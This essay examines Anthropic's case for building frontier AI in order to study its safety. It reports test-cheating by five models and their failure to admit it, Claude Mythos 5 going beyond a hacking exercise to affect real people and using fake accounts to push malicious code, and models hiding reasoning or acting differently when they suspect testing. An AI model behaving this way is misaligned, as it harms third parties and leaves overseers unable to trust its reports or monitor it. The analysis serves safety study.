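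Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. If the problem is easy, existing methods are nearly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and economic disruption. If it is hard but solvable, careful research could make the difference. If it can't be solved, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to find convincing evidence of this and raise the alarm. Anthropic warned that an unsolvable problem might look like an easy one until very powerful systems exist.

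### Does this feed the race?

A company that builds frontier models to study them also competes with the other companies building them. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023, writing that it must avoid speeding up dangerous technology but that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems.

It replied partly that powerful AI was coming anyway, so it was better to have careful developers at the front. It also said that it generally didn't publish research that made models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and began releasing it only when the best public models had nearly caught up. It planned to commit not to build models beyond certain levels of ability unless it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models.

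Anthropic's restraint was real, but it didn't keep the company out of the race. Although Anthropic hadn't released anything, a false rumour about it led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT.

Its safety research also made AI much easier to sell. ChatGPT depended on a version of the 2017 method for learning from human preferences, which turned a program that continued text into one that answered questions. Anthropic notes that people argue about whether such work "really" counts as safety research, and reasonably says that it does, because later methods built on it.

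The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic's research reduces the risk of disaster from AI and how much the extra competition raises it. Nobody has measured either effect. If the research cut the risk by a fifth and the competition raised it by some fraction *b*, the risk would be 0.8 × (1 + *b*) times what it would have been without Anthropic, so Anthropic would reduce it overall only if *b* were less than a quarter. The reduction also depends on other laboratories adopting the research, since Anthropic can't make the world safe by fixing only its own models.

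The company's incentives are a further problem. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that its safety work depended largely on access to frontier technology, so a failed training run or a missed breakthrough would be a setback for safety. If he is right, nearly anything that makes Anthropic's models stronger can count as safety work, so it is hard to say what evidence would persuade the company to fall behind on purpose.

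By November 2026, Anthropic was at least level with its rivals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 as the world's most powerful model. Anthropic therefore has the access to the strongest models that it wanted, and its rivals have a strong competitor to catch.

Its reply also leaves concentration of power largely unaddressed. Responding to Anthropic's talk of safety, a Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, objected to the company's military work and said the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology. Careful testing inside a company doesn't prevent that, because a model can pass every test and still benefit only its owner.

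### What behavioural tests could show in 2026

Tests have found serious faults in frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported in July on five models that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested on cyber-security tasks. All five cheated, as the boat had, and most would not admit it when asked.

A more serious incident became public in August. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection. In 9 of the 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*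 (2026) reported that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Earlier tests had detected both faults, and Anthropic had described them in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, but it had underestimated what the faults could lead to. In its September *System Card* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

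Newer models have behaved better. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, and Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own tests. If training caused the improvement, it is an example of how Amodei's approach should work. Researchers find a fault, change the training and measure the result. But XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about the cause. The newer models might have better aims or might be better at noticing when they are being tested.

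The two explanations can produce identical results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, testers will see misbehaviour in 10 per cent of runs. If it suspects a test half the time, they will see 5 per cent, and if it does so 90 per cent of the time, 1 per cent. In the last case the model looks ten times safer than in the first, though its behaviour in real situations hasn't changed.

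Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity as well as its answers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In the example above, a rise of that size would reduce visible misbehaviour only from 6.5 to 5.7 per cent, so it couldn't by itself explain a large improvement. But cheema finds the reporting unclear and notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than it believes.

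Researchers can test the explanations against each other by suppressing a model's internal signs of suspicion and rerunning the test. When Anthropic did this in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A large increase in misbehavior would mean that good results had depended on the model noticing the test. A small increase would be encouraging, though researchers could never be sure they had suppressed all of the suspicion.

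The problem looked more serious in December, when the institute found that recent models often suspected they were being tested and sometimes behaved differently when they thought someone was watching. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave.

When tests can't settle how a model will behave, developers can monitor it as it works, usually by having another AI read its actions and written reasoning and block anything dangerous. This can work even if the model has bad aims, as long as the monitor can catch it. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models can do more without writing down their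 reasoning, and can better control what they write when told to. The institute still considers monitors useful, and it measured what models can do when instructed, not what they do without being told to.

These results support Anthropic's claim that some problems appear only in very capable models, since a weak model can't recognise a test or hide its reasoning well. They also mean that the strongest models, which Amodei most wanted to study, are becoming the hardest to study by observation. More realistic tests would help, because a model has less reason to suspect them, but they can be dangerous. The exercise that revealed so much about Mythos 5 had a live internet connection, which the institute no longer provides as standard in its cyber tests.
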